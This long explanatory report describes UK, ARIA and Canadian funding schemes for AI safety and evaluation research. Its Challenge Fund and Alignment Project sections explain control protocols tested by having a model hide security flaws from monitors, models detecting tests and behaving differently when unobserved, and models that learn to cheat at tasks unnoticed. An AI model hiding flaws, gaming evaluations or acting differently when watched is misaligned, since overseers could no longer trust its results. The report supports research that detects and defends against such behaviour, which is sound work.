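Of all the winning projects, PRIV-LOC comes closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation, because it measures a skill that a stalker could use. It concerns the risk that somebody will use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to work out where a person's photo was taken. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide* lists covert surveillance and the exposure of people's private details among the dangers. All three project leads co-wrote *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), which tested 25 models.

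**Projects that build something.** The Imperial team is working on protected computing systems whose separate components can communicate only through controlled channels, according to c3infer's *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference*. The systems are meant to let people use an AI model without exposing their data. The researchers will have to test their own software, but those tests wouldn't show how a given AI model behaves.

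Hawes and Chang want to build AI that helps people with hard choices, such as life-changing decisions between options that reflect different values. Hawes argues that people already ask AI systems for help with such decisions, although nobody designed the systems for this. Bronstein's project seems to match AISI's description of tools that help users assess whether content is reliable. AEGIS is harder to classify. Its full name describes an AI-enabled guide for investment strategies, which suggests a tool, but the team may also study the risks of using AI in finance.

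Several of the projects that study society concern people at work. AISI's summary mentions research on how automation affects operators' skills, training in AI risks for union workers, and the risks of using AI in local government decisions. The training is probably part of Neff's project at Queen Mary, and the local government work probably belongs to the Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin team.

Other projects study settings where a mistake could be especially harmful. The Health and Safety Executive's project covers high-hazard industries, Newtons Tree's covers clinical care, and Ulster University's covers the courts. Macrae's project at Nottingham aims to develop ways of investigating AI incidents so that organisations can learn from them, which would help in any of these fields. Babuta and colleagues at the Turing Institute study how people could use AI-generated content to worsen public disorder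 after an event such as a terrorist attack.

The projects cover a wide range of topics, but no title mentions schools, insurance or energy supply, which are all in the guidance. However, AISI counts education among the fields the projects cover, so one of the broader projects may include it.

### How much of this was evaluation research

Five of the 20 projects mainly test AI systems. If each received the maximum grant, they would account for £1 million of the scheme's £4 million.

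This count is uncertain because it is based on the projects' titles. It would fall to four without Leeds, and could rise to nine if the projects on clinical language models, judicial agents, wearable devices and synthetic data turned out to consist mostly of tests. Newtons Tree, for instance, might check how often a language model makes mistakes in a hospital before deciding how doctors should oversee it. Even nine would be less than half of the 20 winners.

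Only PRIV-LOC and Bibi's project look much like the tests of individual systems that AISI was trying to buy through its bounty at the same time. Counting the whole £4 million as money for AI safety evaluations would therefore be a mistake, and judging the scheme mainly by the number of tests it produced would be unfair, since AISI had set out to fund something else.

### How much each project received

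AISI has published only the upper limit of £200,000 per project. A partial search of UKRI's public records found no individual award amounts, but they may be listed under a title or reference number that is hard to connect to the scheme. Anyone who needs them could send a freedom of information request to UKRI or DSIT.

The missing figures make it hard to compare projects. One person interviewing workers for a year costs much less than a team of three running experiments on dozens of commercial models. If the evaluation projects asked for more than the others, their share of the money would be greater than a quarter.

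### The second phase

AISI designed the first phase as preparation for a second. It told applicants that the main signs of success would be a shared understanding of systemic AI safety and a list of promising directions for larger grants in phase two. UKRI also promised "more substantial awards" in future rounds when it recruited reviewers. The prospect of a larger grant gave small teams a good reason to accept a short first one with no extensions.

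AISI doesn't seem to have opened that second phase. Its announcement of the winners covered what they would do over the next 12 months but didn't mention further funding. By mid-2025 its grants page described the scheme as closed to applicants, with the 20 projects under way, and didn't mention another round either. In August 2025 the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) encouraged unsuccessful applicants from "Systemic Safety Phase 1" to try the Alignment Project instead. This advice was more helpful for someone with an idea about controlling AI agents than for someone who wanted to study hospital procedures.

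There is no public explanation of what happened to the remaining £4.5 million, but AISI's priorities may have changed. On 24 February 2025, Peter Kyle, who had become Technology Secretary after the election, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee about the institute's new name. Kyle (2025) explained that it better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Research on judges or trade unions fits this focus less well than it fitted the broader aims of 2024, but the letter doesn't show that anyone cancelled the second phase for this reason.

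No published budget links the money to the £5 million Challenge Fund, which AISI opened soon after Kyle's letter. The amounts are similar, the maximum grant is the same, and the fund's description includes disruption to financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. But the Challenge Fund invited applications only from academic institutions and non-profits, so a company such as Newtons Tree could win a systemic safety grant but couldn't have used the Challenge Fund to continue the work.

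## Applying to the Challenge Fund

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the £5 million Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025 and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profits in any country. Unlike the systemic grants, the fund covered research on AI models themselves and allowed researchers abroad to lead projects.

### Where evaluation work fitted

The fund's four priority areas were safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, according to Business Wales' *Challenge Fund*. Evaluation wasn't a separate area, but each area has things to test, and the AI Security Institute wanted outside researchers to help develop "AI tools, evaluations, and mitigations".

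The clearest opening was in control, which UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* describes as the design and evaluation of control protocols. A control protocol is a set of checks meant to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it. Suppose a company has a powerful model write its code and a weaker but more trusted model pick out the most suspicious 5% for human reviewers. To test this protocol, an evaluator could tell the powerful model to hide security flaws in some of the code, then count how many the reviewers catch. The evaluator would also have to measure how much good code gets through, because a protocol that blocked everything would catch every flaw but leave the company with no code to use.

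In the other areas, an evaluator might measure how long a skilled attacker needs to get past a model's safeguards, whether a model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved, or whether call-centre staff can spot an AI agent posing as a customer.

Dangerous-capability evaluations were a less obvious fit, because testing whether a model can carry out a cyber-attack doesn't by itself improve anyone's defences. But AISI gave cyber-attacks and misuse as examples of suitable fields, and it accepted proposals outside the four areas. About three months after the launch, it revised its priorities to follow its research agenda more closely, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. That agenda includes several dangerous capabilities, so the revision probably helped people who wanted to test for them. Anyone who had drafted a proposal in March needed to check it against the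 new priorities.

Whatever the topic, applicants had to show a "clear pathway to impact". An evaluator could explain which decision the test would inform and how AISI could run it on new models. Applicants also had to show that the research wouldn't happen without the grant, and DSIT promised to prioritise such work in its press release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. This can be harder for a strong team to show, because the track record that makes its proposal credible also makes it more likely to find money elsewhere. A specific funding gap is easier to defend than a general claim of need. For example, a team might have a working benchmark but no money to pay experts to attempt its tasks and provide a human score for comparison.

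### Who could apply

The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), the entry on the government's grants website, invited applications from researchers at academic institutions, research bodies and non-profits, subject to background checks. AISI explained some of these terms in July 2025, in its answers to applicants for the Alignment Project. It counted an organisation as academic if the organisation could receive money from its country's main research funder, such as the National Science Foundation in the United States. A non-profit had to be legally registered as one in its own country. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, so most PhD students could join a project but not lead it.

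If AISI read the Challenge Fund's rules in the same way, an independent researcher or an informal group would have needed a university or charity to employ the project lead. A new non-profit might have met the definition, but it could still have failed the background checks. The Alignment Project's checks covered the applicant's finances, and AISI would not proceed with an application if it found signs of financial instability.

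The official Contracts Finder notice, *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* (2025), lists the fund as suitable for small and medium-sized businesses and unsuitable for voluntary, community and social enterprises. This is nearly the opposite of AISI's own rule, which admitted non-profits and excluded companies. The mistake may have arisen because the notice uses a form designed for contracts. A charity that relied on the notice alone might have decided not to apply, and a small company might have wasted time on a proposal.

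### From first form to decision

Applicants went through two stages on the government's online grants portal. The table gives the timetable from AISI's grants page.

| Step | What happened | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligibility statement and expression of interest | The applicant confirmed eligibility, outlined the research and justified the budget | AISI made its shortlist 2–4 weeks after submission |
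| Full application | The applicant refined the proposal with an AISI research sponsor | Typically 2 weeks |
| Decision | AISI assessed the full application | Within 4 weeks |
| Grant funding agreement | Both sides agreed terms, milestones and reporting duties | No published limit |
| Kick-off meeting | The team met AISI to begin the project | Within 2 weeks of signing |

At the slowest of these speeds, a decision would take ten weeks, so an applicant who applied on the last day, 1 August 2025, could have expected an answer by about 10 October. The entry on the grants website allowed four weeks between signing and the start of the project, rather than two. Background checks and negotiations over the agreement could add more time, so a team would have been unwise to promise a researcher a start date less than four months after submitting the first form.

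As with the systemic grants, AISI did not ask for detailed costs until the second stage, so the first form needed only a short budget summary.

AISI assessed applications as they arrived, so only early applicants had time to try again. Its June update invited people to "re-apply". The notice that Contracts Finder published on 3 July left only 29 days to apply. It set the deadline at 11:59 am, while the grants website gave midnight as the closing time.

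The £5 million would pay for 25 grants of the maximum size or 100 of the minimum. AISI received over a hundred applications in the first three months. At that rate, it would have received at least 160 by August, and roughly 15% to 60% of applicants could have won. By comparison, fewer than 7% won a systemic grant. The estimate for the Challenge Fund assumes that AISI spent the whole budget and that there was no rush before the deadline. Either assumption could easily be wrong, and the true success rate may have been much lower.

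### Working with a research sponsor

AISI gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, a contact at the institute who would help improve the proposal before the final assessment. This was the most unusual part of the process, because in many grant competitions applicants write their proposals alone and learn what the funder thought only after the decision.

A sponsor's advice could be valuable to someone building an evaluation, because AISI keeps many of its tests private and outsiders can't easily tell which gaps it has already filled. Suppose a team proposes 40 tasks in which an AI agent must break into a simple website. A sponsor might know that current models already pass most tasks of this kind, and suggest a harder network with several computers before the team spends a year on the project. The sponsor could also explain what AISI would need to use the finished test, such as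 a version that runs in Inspect. AISI also offered computing resources on a case-by-case basis, which could matter a great deal to a small non-profit that wants to run long tasks many times.

The arrangement also gave AISI a lot of influence. AISI helped shape the proposals, chose the winners, met the teams regularly and might later use what they built. It had relied on outside reviewers and an expert panel for the systemic grants, but its public description of the Challenge Fund mentions no outside reviewers. The description also doesn't make clear whether sponsors could help decide on proposals they had worked on.

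The risk to independence is greatest for research on AISI's own work. A researcher who suspected that AISI's cyber tests overstated what models can do would have had to develop the proposal with AISI's help and then ask AISI to pay for it. There is no public evidence that a sponsor steered anyone away from an awkward question. It seems more likely that applicants who need the money accept most of the sponsor's suggestions and the funded projects come to share AISI's assumptions, which would defeat part of the purpose of paying outsiders.

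Two weeks of discussion is not long, however, and a researcher with a clear plan can decline advice. Keeping the original expression of interest would help the team show later which parts of the design came from the sponsor. Published papers could then disclose the sponsor's role along with the funding. It is also sensible to ask before signing whether AISI can delay or prevent publication.

### Costs, overheads and ownership

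AISI published cost guidance in mid-2025, after applicants said they found the budget confusing. The guidance explained which costs were eligible and how to present them, and was mainly for people writing a full application.

The Alignment Project opened soon afterwards, and its rules on overheads are probably a good guide to the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) approach. Overheads are general running costs, such as rent and finance staff, that support a project but don't belong to it alone. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* gives applicants three options, including claiming no overheads or claiming a flat 20% of labour costs. AISI could process an application much faster if the applicant chose the flat rate.

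At the flat rate, a £120,000 budget with £90,000 for salaries would include £18,000 for overheads, leaving £12,000 for computing, travel and payments to outside experts. That is tight for a project that needs many long runs on commercial models, so the team might do better to employ fewer people or ask AISI for computing resources. Only the host organisation could claim overheads, so a partner non-profit would have to cover its own rent from other income. Research universities often calculate their overheads at well above 20% of salaries, and some might have been reluctant to host a project on those terms.

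The grants page has no rule on who owns the results, because the grant funding agreement covers ownership. AISI included separate terms for international recipients among the documents for applicants. For the Alignment Project, DSIT published its standard agreement but warned that partners funding other projects might use different terms. Evaluators should check any of these agreements for a duty to publish as well as for the ownership clause, since published test answers can leak into training data.

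### How the payment rule changed

Under the original rule, AISI paid the grant when the project was complete. By June 2025 it had switched to monthly payments in arrears, because applicants had asked for changes and small organisations had trouble covering their costs.

In this example, a non-profit with a £120,000 grant for a 12-month project spends £10,000 each month, and AISI pays each claim one month after receiving it. The table shows how much of the non-profit's spending AISI has yet to reimburse at the end of each month, just before any payment arrives.

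| End of month | Total spent | Own money tied up: payment at completion | Own money tied up: monthly arrears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 2 | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| 3 | £30,000 | £30,000 | £20,000 |
| 6 | £60,000 | £60,000 | £20,000 |
| 12 | £120,000 | £120,000 | £20,000 |
| 13 | £120,000 | £120,000 | £10,000 |

Under the original rule, the non-profit has to cover the full £120,000 before it receives anything, whereas the new rule never requires it to cover more than £20,000 at a time. An organisation with £50,000 in reserves would have run out of money after five months under the original rule, but could finish the project under the new one.

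If the non-profit had to borrow the money at 8% a year, it would pay about £5,600 in interest under the original rule, because it would wait an average of seven months for each pound to be repaid. With monthly payments, the average wait would fall to six weeks and the interest to about £1,200.

Real projects rarely spend the same amount each month. If the team bought much of its computing at the start, it might spend £32,000 in the first month and £8,000 in each of the other 11. It would then need £40,000 by the end of the second month, twice as much as in the even-spending example. Spreading out the purchases would reduce this amount, and one of AISI's rare advance payments could also help. In the even-spending example, a £20,000 advance would cover the whole gap.

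Late payments are another danger, because AISI paid only after the team had reported on its milestones. If a dispute over one milestone held up payments for two months, the non-profit that spends evenly would also have £40,000 tied up. The team should choose milestones it can control, such as "Complete 20 tasks and test them on two models". "Show that the monitor catches 90% of attacks" is risky because the research may find that the monitor catches only half, which would still be a useful result.

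### Who won

AISI doesn't seem to have published a list of Challenge Fund winners, and no award has been publicly confirmed. DSIT promised in its press release to announce the successful projects within 12 weeks, which would have been by 28 May 2025 if counted from the launch. UKAuthority took this to mean a decision within 12 weeks of each submission, which makes more sense for a fund that stayed open for five months. In its June update, AISI gave the number of applications but named no winners.

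It is unclear from the official notices how many grants AISI made, or how much of the £5 million it spent. Contracts Finder (2025) lists the fund as closed and shows no recipients, but it uses the same standard wording for closed notices whether the buyer is still considering applicants or received no suitable offers. The notice gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and the end of the contract, so the date is probably a placeholder.

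The new payment rule may have made the winners harder to trace, because government departments routinely publish only individual payments above £25,000. A £120,000 grant paid in full at the end of a project would appear in those lists, but the same grant paid in 12 monthly instalments of £10,000 would not. Even a £200,000 grant spread over a year would fall below the threshold, at less than £17,000 a month. The government's yearly data on grants would be a better place to look, and readers could also ask DSIT for the recipients, amounts and project titles in a single freedom of information request.

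Researchers may also name the fund in their papers. A general acknowledgement of AISI isn't enough to identify a winner, because AISI supports researchers through other schemes too.

AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants to apply to the Alignment Project, which opened two days before the Challenge Fund closed.

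## The Alignment Project and its funding for benchmarks and evaluation

The Alignment Project is the largest fund the AI Security Institute (AISI) has run. Unlike the Challenge Fund, it accepted applications from companies. It offered £50,000 to £1 million per project for research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and control (preventing harm from systems that don't). Researchers could propose benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems or safety methods, but these proposals competed with others on topics ranging from economic theory to new ways of training models.

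### Where the money came from

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (about $20 million). The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes support through grants, private investment for companies, and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS). This was a large sum for the field. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

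In February 2026, new partners and £12 million in extra funding brought the Alignment Project's total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. In the table below, which groups the partners by type, CIFAR is the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and ARIA is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body.

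| Type of funder | Partners at launch | Partners added by February 2026 | Amounts announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments and research funders | AISI, Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, UKRI, ARIA | Australian AI Safety Institute | None |
| Companies | AWS, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft | £5.6 million from OpenAI; up to £5 million in credits from AWS |
| Philanthropists and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | None |

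The public share of the £27 million is unknown because the announcements include amounts for only two partners, OpenAI and AWS. OpenAI gave about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. If the total includes the AWS credits, which is unclear from the announcements, the two companies could account for up to 39% of it, not counting any contributions from Anthropic or Microsoft.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant didn't influence how AISI chose projects. AISI already had a pool of expert-reviewed proposals, and the grant was meant to fund more of them in the current round.

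The partners don't seem to have pooled all their money. A German team received its grant from DSIT. Two researchers at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, are each receiving $165,000 for a year, with an option to extend for another. If those are Canadian dollars, each grant is worth roughly £90,000 and probably came from a Canadian partner. The AI Security Institute warned in its application guide that each funder might score proposals by its own criteria, and that funders other than DSIT might set different terms. Applicants therefore had good reason to ask early which funder was likely to pay.

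### Whether AISI awarded the full £27 million

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described the £27 million as the total funding "available", and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* used similar wording. But AISI later wrote on the fund's website that it had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round.

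The later version is plausible. Dividing £27 million among 60 projects gives an average of £450,000, well within the fund's range. OpenAI intended its money for the first round, and AISI has since dropped its plan for a second round in 2026, which would make sense if the first had used up the budget. But AISI still expected to hold that second round when it announced the 60 winners, so it either had money left or expected to raise more. The website's author may have mistaken the size of the fund for the amount awarded.

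AISI probably committed most of the £27 million to the first round, but only a list of individual grants would show whether it did. If it committed the full amount, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects of the same average size, so the extra money nearly doubled the number of projects funded.

The fund normally pays grants monthly in arrears, as the Challenge Fund did after its rule change. Projects can last two years, so some of the money will probably not be paid until 2028.

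### Who could apply, and on what terms

Researchers in any country could apply from a university, non-profit, start-up or independent team. The fund covered all eligible costs. Projects were to last 6 to 24 months, with one year as the default.

The AI Security Institute told applicants that universities and non-profits would normally receive grants, but that a company might receive venture capital in exchange for shares. A small testing company therefore had to consider whether it would sell shares to fund a benchmark that might never earn any money. A business could also be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in certain UK subsidies over three financial years.

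AISI also welcomed teams of one or two people and said it might match independent researchers with an organisation that could manage the grant. This was more generous than the Challenge Fund, where a researcher without an employer would probably have had to find such an organisation themselves.

The AI Security Institute invited applications on the government's grants website from people "just beginning to explore" the research areas. But it told career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence that they had delivered relevant work, and it wouldn't pay for training. The invitation seems to have been mainly for experienced researchers from other fields, such as statisticians who had never worked on AI safety.

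Recipients own what they create, but they must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use it and to license it to others. This could matter to someone building a benchmark with secret answers, because they would no longer fully control who sees the answers. AISI left publication to be decided case by case, depending on the funder.

The Alignment Project's funding agreement was with the host university, so it ended if the lead researcher moved to another one. If a team couldn't finish its project and didn't have a good reason, the funder could stop paying or ask for some of the money back.

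### How AISI chose 60 projects from over 800

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects from eight countries.

Applicants began with a short expression of interest. AISI assessed its relevance, feasibility and originality, whether the results would be useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver them with the money requested. A proposal had to meet all of these criteria. Asking for more money didn't count against applicants if they could justify it.

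The timetable for this stage was very tight, with applications due on 10 September 2025 and AISI planning to announce the shortlist on 17 September. If AISI had started reading only after the deadline, it would have had to assess about 160 applications per working day. It may well have started earlier or finished late, but most applicants could still expect only a quick reading. Rejected applicants received no individual feedback, so a team that had proposed a benchmark couldn't tell whether AISI disliked the idea, the budget or the team.

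Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor from AISI, twice as long as typical in the Challenge Fund. AISI kept sponsors off the final assessment panel so that they wouldn't argue for projects they had helped to write. It had not made this clear for the Challenge Fund. Sponsors still had considerable influence because they carried out the quality review that determined the shortlist. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and almost 60% of the shortlist won funding.

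One of the winners was LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is also on the fund's advisory board. According to the AI Security Institute, the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing winners. The institute had also promised to take conflicts of interest into account. There is no evidence that Bengio took part in the decision, but a published record of recusals would make this easier to check.

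AISI had planned to notify applicants between 5 and 19 November 2025 but didn't announce the winners until February 2026. Some may have heard privately much earlier. A team that relied on the published dates to hire a researcher, and heard nothing until February, could have had to find three months of salary elsewhere.

### What AISI wanted from benchmarks

*Our priority research areas*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI), lists two goals for the Alignment Project: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and designing systems that don't attempt them. Benchmark design and evaluation was one of the research areas, and AISI wanted tests for scalable oversight and control.

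Scalable oversight means supervising AI work that people lack the expertise, money or time to check fully. Suppose an AI system writes programs of 10,000 lines each, and a human reviewer has one hour to check each one. A benchmark author could collect 200 such programs and plant a serious flaw in half of them. Reviewers would judge some programs alone and others with help from a second AI system. Since the author knows where the flaws are, the results would show whether the help made reviewers more accurate or only more confident.

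AISI was particularly interested in benchmarks for reward models. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simple benchmark contains pairs of answers, one better than the other, and measures how often the reward model gives the better one a higher score. It is hard to find pairs where the worse answer looks better to anyone but an expert, and then to prove which answer is better. Even a reward model that gets 95% of pairs right may be unsafe, because training pushes the other model towards whatever scores well, including answers that exploit the remaining errors.

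For control, AISI wanted tests of whether safety measures work against a model trying to get around them, as in the earlier example of a model hiding flaws in code. The results depend on how good the attacking model is. A monitor that catches 90% of one model's attacks may catch far fewer of its successor's, so the benchmark is much more useful if other researchers can easily rerun it with a new attacker.

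The tests that AISI had sought through its bounty would have fitted this fund less well, because here AISI was looking for "mitigations", meaning ways to reduce a danger. A test of whether an agent can copy itself to another computer only measures a danger. An applicant could have adapted the test by adding a monitor and measuring how often it stopped the agent in time.

AISI also required research to go beyond "incremental improvements", which would have made it hard to get money for updating an old benchmark. Yet benchmarks need these updates, and university researchers get little credit for making them.

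### Evaluation projects among the winners

The table below covers eight of the 60 winning projects. A project counts as evaluation research if its stated outputs include a test, benchmark or measuring tool that others could use on an AI system. Experiments that only check the team's own method don't count, since almost any technical project includes them. AISI described three of these projects in its announcement. Descriptions of the other five come from Amii, the German institute ELLIS, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* and, for the project on human–AI interactions, TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

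| Project | Researchers or organisation | Evaluation research? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models that notice when someone is testing them | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | Yes |
| Correcting misaligned behaviour through continuing training | Linglong Kong | No |
| An AI system with a component that checks its hypotheses | LawZero | No |
| Rules and incentives for AI systems | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | No |
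| A more predictable way to train models | Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | No |
| A mathematical model of how training causes misalignment | Benjamin Van Roy | No |
| Data that reflects people's honest preferences | John Duchi, Benjamin Van Roy, Ramesh Johari | No |
| Designing human–AI interactions | Alex Smolin, Piotr Dworczak | No, judging by its title |

Only one of the eight meets the rule. The eight are a poor basis for estimating the share among all 60, because AISI chose three of them to show the range of the fund, and the other five are here because their institutions publicised them. A reader could apply the same rule to the full list of awardees, which is linked from AISI's announcement.

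Kong's project is the closest of the others to benchmark work. It deals with models that learn over time to cheat at their tasks or drift from their original purpose without the user noticing. Kong will test whether a statistical method can correct this during training. The planned result is a correction method, but the team will need a way to measure the cheating, which could become a benchmark if published separately.

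LawZero's project builds checks into the system itself. One component proposes hypotheses and another verifies them, and both communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the verifier to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues its own aims. An outside evaluator would still have to test whether this works.

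An Alignment Project grant to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen pays for five researchers to work full time for two years on test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. This matters for nearly every kind of safety evaluation, because a model that behaves well only during tests will score better than it should.

For example, a model might refuse 99% of harmful requests in a standard test but only 80% when the same requests appear in what looks like an ordinary customer's conversation. Researchers could measure this gap by comparing versions of a test that differ in realism. But a capable model may recognise even the most realistic version as a test, so a small gap could mean either that the model behaves consistently or that it recognised every version.

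The team therefore also plans to develop probes, which look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity, and code for steering, which changes that activity. A researcher might use steering to make a model act as though nobody were testing it, then see whether it behaves less safely. The team will also publish instructions for training "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known fault. Researchers can use these to check the probes, because a probe that misses test awareness in a model trained to have it can't be trusted on other models.

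The ELLIS Institute (2026) says the work will address models that behave differently in evaluation and deployment. All the results, including the benchmarks, will be open source. This lets other researchers check and reuse them, but future models may train on the benchmarks and become better at recognising tests. The Tübingen team could keep a small set of examples private to test whether scores on the public ones remain reliable.

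### Funding after the first round

In February 2026 both AISI and the government said that a second round would open that summer. By August AISI thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026, and it gave no reason on the fund's website.

AISI still expects to run other academic grant programmes and directs applicants to its grants page for news. If AISI means "academic" strictly, the start-ups and independent researchers that could apply in 2025 may be ineligible next time unless they have a university partner.

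The government has announced more money for AI security since then, but little of it is clearly meant for outside evaluators. HM Treasury's plan of 24 October 2026, published just before the Budget, leaves open whether AISI will award any of its extra £120 million as grants.

The same plan includes a £25 million "challenge fund" to support British AI and cybersecurity innovators. The fund is part of the National Cyber Shield, a £60 million programme that will use AI agents to improve Britain's cyber defences, and is not a new round of AISI's Challenge Fund. Depending on the rules, a company that tests defensive agents might have a chance of funding, but a university team studying deception in language models probably wouldn't.

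Another possibility is AI verification, which means checking claims about how a company developed, tested and assessed its AI systems. On 12 October 2026, the government promised in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* to give details of its support for this work "in the coming months". Verification overlaps with evaluation but doesn't always require building new tests. For example, a verifier might just confirm that a company ran a test on the model it released.

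### Testing AI agents through ARIA's Scaling Trust

ARIA, one of the Alignment Project's funders, also has its own programme for AI agents, Scaling Trust. It has nearly £50 million for tools and research that would let agents work together securely on people's behalf, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. For example, one company's purchasing agent might negotiate with another company's sales agent, and each company would want to be sure its agent couldn't leak secrets or accept a fraudulent deal.

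Most of this money isn't for evaluation. Of the seven projects that ARIA lists under tools, only one has evaluation in its title. The RDI Foundation is developing ProtoSage and ProtoBench to improve and measure agents' ability to reverse-engineer cryptographic protocols, audit them and verify that they are sound. These protocols are the rules that computers follow to communicate securely. The same skills could help a defender fix a flaw or an attacker exploit it, so ProtoBench may also be useful as a dangerous-capability evaluation.

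ARIA also runs a competition called the Arena, in which agents and tools face open-ended tasks and opponents trying to defeat them. This can reveal weaknesses that a fixed benchmark misses, because the opponents can change their tactics. But an agent's result depends on who else enters, so wins from different years may not be comparable.

Scaling Trust has a rolling call for tools and theory, and ARIA awards grants every quarter, so it is easier to plan for than AISI's unscheduled programmes. But an evaluator would need to show how a proposed test would help agents work together securely. A general benchmark of model behaviour would probably be out of scope.

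## Public schemes outside the UK

Canada and the European Union have the clearest public funding outside the UK for external testing of AI systems. Canada gives grants to university researchers for many kinds of AI safety work, including some evaluation. The European Commission held a tender in 2025 to buy the risk assessments and tests it needs to enforce the EU's AI Act.

### How Canada's grants work

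Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million. The government gave C$27 million (about £15 million) to CIFAR, one of the Alignment Project's funders, to run a programme of independent research with Canada's three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. CIFAR said the programme would support research areas including the evaluation of advanced AI models, privacy and the detection of AI-generated content.

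Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme's co-directors planned to start with known and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. In early 2025, a test for biased answers would therefore have suited the programme better than a test of whether an AI agent could escape human control. The range widened when CIFAR contributed up to C$1 million to the Alignment Project (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*).

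CIFAR had announced 24 projects by the end of March 2026. The first ten each won a one-year Catalyst Grant of C$100,000 (about £55,000). Each grant supports up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, 2025). Paying two researchers C$50,000 each would leave nothing for computing, so a team planning large experiments would need other funding.

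In November 2025, CIFAR awarded C$700,000 each to two "Solution Networks", larger teams with two years to build something that people outside research can use. Four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project followed in February 2026. Each receives C$165,000 for a year, and CIFAR may extend them for a second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Extending all four at the same rate would bring their total cost to C$1.32 million, so CIFAR's C$1 million commitment would cover only two extensions. In March, CIFAR announced eight second-round Catalyst Projects, which together received just over C$1 million.

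These awards add up to a little over C$4 million, about 15% of the C$27 million. The programme's own spending is somewhat lower, because Canada's International Development Research Centre is paying for part of one Solution Network. It is unclear how CIFAR will divide the rest between new grants, fellowships and running costs, but there seems to be enough for several more rounds.

### Who could apply in Canada

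CIFAR's second Catalyst call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), offered smaller grants of up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years. One or two people could lead a project, and each needed a faculty post at a Canadian university. The main lead also had to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities, such as law, economics or philosophy.

This rule excluded a computer scientist working alone, even one with a good benchmark. But CIFAR strongly encouraged partnerships with technical researchers and offered to introduce applicants to people in other fields. It also invited proposals for new ways to evaluate AI using social science methods. For example, a legal scholar might know which mistakes in a tenancy dispute could lead to someone losing their home, and a computer scientist could turn those mistakes into a test for chatbots.

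An independent evaluator couldn't lead a project but could work for one, since CIFAR's grant covered professional and technical services. It also covered salaries, equipment, travel and the cost of protecting intellectual property. CIFAR capped computing at 20% of a project's costs, which is C$14,000 a year for a project of the maximum size. If one full run of a benchmark on one model costs C$200, that pays for 70 runs, or seven on each of ten models. It would pay for fewer runs of long tasks with AI agents, where a single run can cost much more.

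Applicants had six weeks, from 3 October to 14 November 2025, to write a proposal of up to seven pages. CIFAR's research council and outside experts then scored it on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Potential societal impact | 35% |
| Originality and significance | 25% |
| Research excellence of the applicants | 15% |
| Feasibility | 15% |
| Mix of disciplines in the team | 10% |

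These weights favour a useful idea over a famous applicant. For example, a proposal that scores 9 out of 10 for impact and 5 for excellence gets 3.9 points from these two criteria, while one with the scores reversed gets 3.1. A benchmark builder would therefore have benefited from explaining who would use the results and what they would do differently.

CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects and funded eight. The eight projects received over C$1 million in total, so the average award was more than C$125,000, close to the C$140,000 maximum. CIFAR doesn't seem to have funded the two extra projects by making each award much smaller.

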